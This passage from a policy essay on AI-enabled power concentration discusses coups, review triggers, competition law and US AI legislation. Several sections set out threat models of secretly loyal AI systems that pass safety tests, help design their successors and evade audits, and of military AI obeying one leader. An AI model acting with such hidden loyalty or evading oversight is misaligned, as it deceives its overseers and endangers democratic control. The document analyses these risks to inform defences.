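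Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions. A company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn the model's origin. Such a model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, and replacing it can take months of work.

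The comparison with Huawei is also weaker because the Chinese developer can't switch off or change weights that an American company already has. AISI counts this stability as one of the benefits of open models. The company depends on the developer mainly for the next version, though that can still be a serious dependence. The chairmen note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a company without access to new versions would fall behind over months, while still having a working product, and could use that time to switch. The three companies the investigation names (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor) also can't show how many companies would find switching hard.

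### When only one error counts as permanent

Commey's full model compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. It adds up each policy's benefits and harms over time, then subtracts a one-off permanent loss, which can arise, for example, because nobody can recall released copies. In the model's own units of welfare, the baseline loss is zero for controlled access, 0.38 for open weights with safeguards, and 0.52 for open weights with few restrictions.

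Setting the loss from controlled access to zero assumes that society can undo whatever goes wrong when a few providers keep control. Commey recognises that this may be wrong, and mentions political capture, a compromised provider and simultaneous service failures as possible permanent losses. Commey therefore tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, with the loss from controlled access ranging from zero to 0.65. Controlled access was the best policy in about 26% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of that range, and in about 13% in the highest quarter. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 18% of all the combinations, but in 8% when the input ranges were narrower and 32% when they were wider.

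Even a small permanent loss from controlled systems can change the ranking. In the baseline, a head start of 1.72 years ranks first, with a welfare of −1.07, and immediate release with safeguards ranks second, with −1.11. A head start keeps the model under its provider's control for a while, so it incurs part of any loss from that control, about 45% at 1.72 years. A loss of roughly 0.10, about a quarter of what the baseline assigns to safeguarded open weights, would be enough to put immediate release ahead of the 1.72-year head start, although a shorter head start might still rank first.

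Nobody has measured these losses, and the loss assigned to political capture should depend on how bad the worst case is. If controlled access let a few people take over a country permanently, even a small chance of that could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### Seizing power with AI

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that mature democracies have almost never had coups. A LessWrong post, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, gives part of the reason. A coup is a coordination problem, because the plotters need many soldiers and officials to go along. Each has to guess what the others will do, because it is dangerous to join a coup that fails or resist one that succeeds. Democracies make the guess easy by giving everyone the same legitimate government to rally around and by spreading the power to refuse across many offices.

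AI could remove this obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in areas like weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and describes three ways they would make a coup easier.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. A head of state might press for military systems that put the leader's commands above the law, and competition with other countries might rush those systems into service without adequate safeguards. The plotters would then not have to guess what anyone else would do. Strikes and civil disobedience after the coup might also fail, because AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could even replace the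 people who had helped with the coup. V-Dem's record of reversals would be a poor guide to a coup of this kind, even though short coups in that record seem easier to undo than the slow dismantling of democracy.

Secret loyalties require even fewer people. A company's chief executive could tell the AI systems that do most of the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would pass its safety tests, help design its own successors, and end up in the government and the army while appearing to serve them. Davidson and co-authors compare a secretly loyal system to a human spy, except that a whole workforce can descend from a few compromised systems.

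Their remaining concern is that a few senior people in a government or an AI company might keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. The coup might be quick, but the advantage behind it could build up unnoticed for a long time.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also recommend that developers share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, which is a limited and deliberate form of proliferation. If sharing involved copying weights, thieves would have more places to steal them from. Full publication would not necessarily make up for a concentrated lead because, as the LessWrong post notes, running AI on a large scale still depends on a few chipmakers and cloud companies.

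### Forethought's estimates

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar work, published probabilities for different routes to extreme power concentration in November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

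A reader who thinks there is a 40% chance that both assumptions hold would get about 9% from this scenario (40% of 23%), and would need separate estimates for the other scenarios. The 23% has wide ranges around it. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it is best read as one informed person's judgement.

Heads of government are involved in more than half of the 23%. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

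That reasoning depends on the company's growth being visible and the government wanting to act. A company that grows openly is in danger from a hostile government, but if the head of government is its partner, the institution best placed to respond doesn't want to, even though the contracts and meetings are just as visible. The 8% may also be too low if governments come to need the company's systems for their own work, as the ministry in the invented case did, or if secret loyalties hide the most important change.

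The next table roughly sorts these two large routes, and the main ones from 80,000 Hours, by how slow and how visible they would probably be. The routes can overlap.

| Route | Build-up | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | Slow; chips and public models are visible, secret military models are not | Possibly a sudden use of military superiority |
| A democratic leader teams up with an AI company | Slow and mostly visible, with innocent explanations | Sudden, or never needed |
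| Military AI obeys one leader | Slow; visible to whoever checks the command rules | Sudden and visible |
| Military AI has secret loyalties | One hidden act in training, then ordinary-looking adoption | Sudden and visible |
| Somebody hacks many military systems at once | Hidden | Sudden; visible once the machines disobey |
| One group gains an overwhelming lead in AI labour | Possibly fast, and mostly hidden inside one organisation | Sudden, or disguised as persuasion |
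| Extreme wealth makes institutions irrelevant | Slow and visible | None |
| People lose the ability to understand what is happening | Slow and mostly hidden | None |

The route with no decisive step and few visible signs is the hardest to imagine, so 80,000 Hours illustrates it with a story about an invented company, Apex AI. Apex gets three of the nine seats on a council that runs American AI development, and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of most of the country's computing power for AI, economic models generated by the council predict collapse, and the attempt fails. By 2035, six years after the company's first breakthrough, its executives and those of its merger partner could seize the council outright but don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and filter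 most of what everyone reads. Elections may still take place in such a world, but they have little influence on what happens.

### A sudden act with a slow preparation

Most of these routes to a sudden seizure of power require long preparation, and the point of no return can come during it. Suppose an army replaces its soldiers with machines over five years, and after three years it has enough of them to defeat everyone who might resist. If the machines obey one person, the point of no return comes at three years, when the country can no longer stop a coup, even if that person waits until the fifth year or never attempts one.

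If a command rule favours one leader, a legislator could read it in the first year and object, but a secret loyalty gives no such opportunity. The decisive act is a few changes to a model's training, and afterwards an observer sees only an army buying software that has passed its tests. The best time to check for a secret loyalty is before deployment, just as the best time to check open weights is before they are uploaded, but checking may not be enough. If the loyalty shows itself in one situation out of 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 situations at random has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and one who tries 10,000 has a 63% chance. An auditor who could also check who changed the training data, and when, would rely less on luck. 80,000 Hours considers audits and tighter security inside AI companies quite tractable.

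There are reasons to doubt that any of this will happen. Militaries may be too cautious to give machines so much power under one person's command. Several developers may stay close enough in capability to check one another, and someone who seized one government would still not control the rest of the world. But these doubts are mostly about how likely the preparation is, and people could observe much of that preparation.

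*New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours article, treats power grabs as perhaps the most important route to extreme concentration of power. It leaves open whether to intervene early, when events look more like a gradual erosion of checks and balances, or late, when they look more like a power grab. In the army's case, intervening late would mean fighting the machines. In the first year, a parliament could still rewrite the command rules or cancel the contract, but opponents would object that no coup was under way.

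## Rules that make gradual change trigger a review

A parliament can prepare for the objection that no coup is under way by agreeing in advance on triggers, which are conditions that start a review or an intervention. For example, it could agree to review the rules on who commands the army's machines once they make up a tenth of its fighting strength. A member who asks for that review in the first year would only have to show that the machines have reached that share, without accusing anyone of plotting.

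### Giving a slow change a date

Several kinds of rule can trigger a review. A bright line, such as a two-term limit for presidents, is a rule so clear that nearly everyone would agree on whether somebody had crossed it. A numerical threshold sets a similarly clear limit on something people can count. An expiry date ends a power or a contract unless somebody renews it, and a scheduled audit takes place on a fixed date whether or not anything seems wrong. A review of accumulated change compares the present with a fixed starting point, so that ten small steps are judged together as one large change.

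The choice between them would have mattered a lot in the invented finance ministry case, where undoing the changes always takes half as long as they have been in place and the point of no return comes in month 48.

| Rule | Review starts in month | Repair complete in month |
|---|---|---|
| The AI contract expires after a year unless parliament renews it | 12 | 18 |
| Review when the audit office has lost a quarter of its investigators | 20 | 30 |
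| Review when one supplier's system does three different jobs | 20 | 30 |
| Audit every two years | 24 | 36 |
| No minister may appoint the head of the audit office | 30 | 45 |
| Audit every three years | 36 | 54 |

The ban on appointing the auditor is the easiest rule to understand, but the ministry doesn't break it until most of the damage is done, which leaves three months to act. The three-year audit happens on schedule but is useless. These dates also make the rules look more effective than they are, because I wrote the rules knowing what the ministry would do. For example, a rule about the number of investigators would miss a ministry that kept all of them but stopped sending them files.

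Unlike the other rules, expiry dates change who has to win a vote. Suppose a parliament is so divided that any motion has only a 30% chance of passing. A permanent power then has a 70% chance of surviving a repeal vote, while a power that expires has a 30% chance of being renewed. One of the American AI bills, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, would have federal rules override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unless Congress extended the override, the states would get their powers back without having to win a vote. The drawback is that a divided parliament also lets useful powers lapse.

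### Knowing what other people will resist

A clear rule also helps people who have no official power. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler needs the support of some groups but not all of them. If the ruler abuses one group and only that group resists, the ruler survives and the group suffers for it. The ruler falls if all the groups resist together. Each group therefore needs to know what the others will count as a violation, and they can agree on this if everybody knows the limit in advance.

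Suppose five groups must all act to stop a ruler. A group that joins loses 1 whether or not the effort succeeds, and gains 3 if it does, so it joins only if it thinks the chance that the other four will join is more than one in three. With a vague rule, each group has a 70% chance of judging a particular step to be a violation, independently of the others. Even a group that is certain the step is a violation sees only a 24% chance ($0.7^4$) that the other four agree, so it doesn't join. All five judge the step to be a violation 17% of the time, and even then none of them acts. If the rule is clear enough that each group has a 98% chance of recognising a violation, the chance that the other four agree rises to 92%, and every group that sees the violation joins.

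Weingast concludes that democracy is stable when it is in officials' own interest to respect its limits. A ruler who expects all five groups to act has no reason to test them. But the groups have different interests, and Weingast does not expect scattered citizens to overcome this easily on their own. A ruler can take from one group and share the proceeds with another in return for its support. The favoured group will defend the other only if it believes that it may be next and will then need that group's help.

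England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, Weingast's main historical example, went roughly this way. The Crown had repressed the Whigs with the help of the Tories. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined to replace him, and the settlement that followed set limits on the Crown that both were prepared to defend. Parliament also put an expiry date on the law that allowed the Crown to discipline a standing army, and for a long time renewed it about once a year.

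This helps when citizens distrust oversight bodies, because nobody has to believe an auditor or a newspaper to know that a president has begun a third term. It helps much less if Svolik is right that many partisan voters knowingly tolerate violations. It's also hard to imagine crowds protesting because a company has exceeded its permitted share of computing power. For most of the measures that matter in AI, the people who need to recognise that a limit has been crossed are probably legislators, judges, employees and rival companies.

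### Control acquired in stages

Competition regulators have used triggers for decades. A merger review normally starts when a transaction has happened or is about to, so a company can escape review by acquiring control gradually. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) faced this problem when it examined Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI.

British law recognises three levels of control over a company. An investor with material influence can affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. One with de facto control can determine the policy, and one with legal control has a controlling interest. *Open and shut*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that a rise from one level to the next can count as a new merger. An increase in control within the same level doesn't count.

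Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It also became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and Microsoft agreed. But the CMA had not considered the 2019 investment worth investigating, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. The CMA has four months to refer a completed merger for a full investigation, starting from the deal or from notice of the material facts, whichever is later. If that period began with the first investment, it ended in November 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

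Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about the new agreements in February 2023. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably had material influence all along and the agreements had not changed that.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, Microsoft offered them jobs, and on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would be replaced. The CMA suspected that Microsoft's part in this revealed de facto control, and on 8 December it asked for comments.

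The CMA announced its decision on 5 March 2025, fifteen months later and one day after formally launching the inquiry, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2025). It found that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The CMA gave particular weight to a change in January 2025, when the two companies loosened their exclusive arrangement for computing power and OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft. Because Microsoft had not moved from material influence to control, there was no merger that the CMA had jurisdiction to review. The CMA added that this was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

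The trigger had occurred by 2019, when the partnership looked too small to matter. By 2023 the partnership mattered a great deal, but the only trigger left was a move to de facto control, which has no "bright line" separating it from strong influence. The CMA almost certainly knew what was happening, because Microsoft had told it. In the timing condition $N+R<P$, $N$ was short and $P$ was a legal deadline that passed before anyone knew how important OpenAI would be.

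A rule about accumulated change would have dealt with this better. If the law had required a new review whenever an investor's total stake had at least doubled since the last review, the CMA would have had two more chances to act, because Microsoft's total rose from $1 billion to about $3 billion in March 2021 and to $13 billion in January 2023. It is less clear whether the CMA should have blocked anything. OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing power, and Microsoft supplied it. By 2025 OpenAI was finding other investors and suppliers under commercial pressure, so the concentration had not become entrenched.

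The CMA also issued separate decisions on Microsoft's dealings with two other AI developers, Mistral AI and Inflection AI. Its reports on the whole market discussed the risks of such partnerships, but it could not use those reports to block one.

### Thirty small purchases

American regulators have tried to deal with companies that grow by buying one rival after another. Under the Merger Guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in December 2023, when a merger is part of a series of acquisitions, the agencies may examine the whole series. They can look at the company's past deals and strategy, and judge the latest purchase by the series' cumulative effect.

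This matters because the ordinary test measures the increase from a single deal. The guidelines presume harm when a merger raises the concentration index (on which a monopoly scores 10,000) by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. Suppose a company with 10% of a market buys thirty rivals with 1% each, one at a time. The first purchase raises the index by 20 points and the last by 78, so no single purchase reaches 100. Together, the purchases raise it by 1,470 points and leave the company with 40% of the market.

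Andrew Ferguson, President Trump's choice for FTC chairman, kept the guidelines in force in February 2025. But they do not bind the courts, and the agencies can rewrite them without going to Congress. They also apply only to acquisitions, so they do not cover a ministry that gives one task after another to the same AI supplier.

### What to measure in AI

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs divide the danger into three parts that a regulator could watch separately. AI has to help a small group acquire power, the group has to use it to disempower most people, and the result has to become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The group might gain power from better models, from hardware, or from combining AI with an advantage it already has, such as a government's security services.

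Hardware is the easiest of these to count. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia made 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's share alone would put the concentration index for chips at nearly 6,900, even if thousands of tiny companies divided the rest. A threshold set at half the market would already have been crossed. That might be a reason to act now, but the threshold couldn't distinguish a dangerous change from the existing situation. For that, the rule would need to record a baseline and cover further increases.

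Triggering reviews based only on the acquisition of power would also be a mistake, because many of the cases caught would be ordinary success. Stead and Hobbs's list of ways power becomes entrenched is more useful. For example, a leader may no longer need the colleagues who could once have removed them, or a society may come to depend on systems it cannot replace. A regulator could ask a ministry each year how long it would take to change suppliers, and start a review if the answer rose from three months to a year.

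The thresholds in the bills before Congress serve a different purpose. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a discussion draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose catastrophic risks, security measures and accidents. That threshold identifies large companies, but it doesn't trigger a review if one of them becomes ten times larger.

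### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

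The September text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

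These dates partly work as a trigger. On 1 January a reporter can ask six companies to name their auditors, and any company that can't will have broken a promise on a known day. But the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Two weeks before the signing, a coalition had argued in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and had asked the Senate to make independent audits compulsory.

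The audits would probably detect some dangerous models, but would detect concentration of power only by accident. The controls are meant to cover what a model can do, whether it behaves as intended, cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unauthorised access to other people's systems. They don't cover who gives the model its orders. A chief executive could keep the company's best model private and use it to plan the takeover of three competitors and to write a friendly senator's bill. The model would have followed its instructions, hacked nothing and made no pathogens, so every layer of the Accord could report that its controls were working.

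A secret loyalty is a partial exception, because an auditor checking a model's alignment might notice that it favours one person. But auditing is immature even for the most studied dangers, and nobody has a standard test for how much control one executive has. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that third-party audits in an earlier proposed framework relied on methods that did not yet exist.

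The board committee seems the best place to raise such a question, since directors can see more than a model's test results. OpenAI's experience is discouraging, though, because most of the board that dismissed Altman was gone within twelve days. The government's side is not obviously independent either, because the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines. That arrangement may be sensible for cyberattacks, but if the danger is a head of government allied with an AI company, the task force works for that head of government.

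### Government evaluators inside the companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would go much further. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills rely on independent verification organisations instead. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, an earlier congressional draft also used outside auditors to evaluate whether companies were mitigating risks adequately.

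This too is mainly a law about dangerous models, but parts of it would reveal concentration. A company can gain a large lead by using a powerful model privately for months, without outsiders knowing until it publishes or sells something. An evaluator who had to test the model before internal use would know it existed. The draft would also let CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Any such limit would make it harder for one company to pull far ahead, whatever the reason for it.

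How the evaluators used this knowledge would depend on their instructions. An evaluator testing whether a model can help make a virus might work in the building for a year and never ask who can log in to the model. Adding that question would be easy. The larger problem is timing, because most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators would start in the middle of 2028.

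### Rules about who gives the orders

Rules aimed directly at concentration would cover people as well as models. They could limit who may direct the most capable systems. For example, a company's charter or a law could forbid any account that lets one person, acting alone, override a model's safeguards or change its training. This is close to a bright line because such an account either exists or doesn't. The same is true of a military command rule that puts one leader's orders above the law.

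Developers could provide the numbers for a review threshold by disclosing their internal use of models. Each quarter, a developer could report how much of its computing power it uses itself, which unreleased models it runs, and how far ahead those models are of the ones customers can buy. A six-month lead might be normal, but a twelve-month lead would trigger a review, without anyone first having to decide whether the company meant harm. Some of this information would have to go to a regulator in confidence, because competitors and foreign governments would also want it.

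Rules could require several people to approve the most consequential actions, such as changing what a model is loyal to or giving it control of weapons. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing a legitimate request and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one.

| Approval needed from | Abuse goes ahead | Legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 5% |
| Two out of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
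| All three | 0.1% | 14% |

Requiring approval from two out of three people is better on both counts than relying on one person. But the table assumes that the approvers decide independently, and three deputies who owe their jobs to the same chief executive may all decide the same way. It would be better to have one approver from the company, one from outside it and one elected by the staff.

These rules don't catch somebody who breaks them in secret. In that case, the most likely source of a warning is an employee. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden change to a model's training, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report rises to 96%. But if AI systems do most of the research and only two people know, it is just 28% even with the same protection. Whistleblower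 laws are therefore most useful while companies still need many people to do the work. The coalition behind the letter to the Senate includes such protections among the measures that go beyond its minimum demands.

### Ways round the rules

Companies and governments respond to thresholds by staying just below them. A developer that faces a review when its lead reaches twelve months can release something every eleven months. Sometimes the rule is meant to cause this, because customers then get the better model a month sooner. A threshold set well before the danger point still restrains anyone who stops just short of it. It is harder to restrain a company that splits one large step into pieces or moves the activity somewhere the rule doesn't count, as happened with the thirty purchases. Counting from a fixed baseline catches the splitting, and occasional random audits catch some of the activity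 that was moved.

Regulators could also use a vaguer test, as the CMA did. It looked at the commercial reality of Microsoft's position as well as the legal form, so Microsoft could not avoid the test merely by having no seat on OpenAI's board. But the review took fifteen months, and at no point could an outsider have said whether Microsoft had met the test. A sensible law might use a clear number to start the review and a broad test to decide it, since a clear number is easier for people to rally around but a broad test is harder to evade.

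Emergencies are harder to deal with because a government can say that a war or a cyberattack leaves no time for three approvals, and sometimes it will be right. Expiry dates are the usual remedy, but they do little when the person who holds the power also signs the renewal. American presidents of both parties have kept renewing the national emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979. South Africa's constitution handles this better. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and every later one needs 60% of the members. A government with 55% of the seats can therefore respond to a real emergency alone, but needs opposition votes to extend it a second time. The 60% rule would not have restrained Orbán's party in Hungary, which had two-thirds of the seats.

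Reviewers can be captured too, and this may happen while the rules are still being written. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Legislators have good reason to read companies' drafts, because companies know the technology, but a company is unlikely to propose a trigger that would subject it to review. Established regulators also come under pressure. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics of the decision argued the British government's demand for economic growth may have influenced the CMA. The decision's stated reasons are consistent with the law, so the accusation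 is hard to test.

Automatic triggers help because a captured reviewer has to explain a missed date, whereas one with full discretion can never start a review without anyone noticing. Letting several bodies start a review helps even more, though it causes more false alarms. If three bodies each have an independent 40% chance of being captured, the chance that all three are captured is about 6%. That figure no longer holds if one party wins a landslide and appoints all three, so each body's members should be appointed by someone different, and their terms should end in different years.

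The last difficulty is that a reviewer strong enough to stop the most powerful companies is itself very powerful. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, long before most of the other measures began. An honest Secretary could use these orders to stop a dangerous model, but a dishonest one could use them to threaten any developer that refused the government's terms, which is a plausible worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The evaluators would also know the secrets of every competing company.

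The best reply is to let evaluators inspect everything but give only the Secretary the power to halt a model. Each order would lapse after 30 days unless a court confirmed it on published evidence. This limit wouldn't have shortened Fable's suspension of nearly three weeks, but it would prevent a temporary order from becoming a permanent means of pressure. Congress would have to include the limit in the law that creates the power, because a Secretary who already had the power without the limit would have strong reason to oppose adding it.
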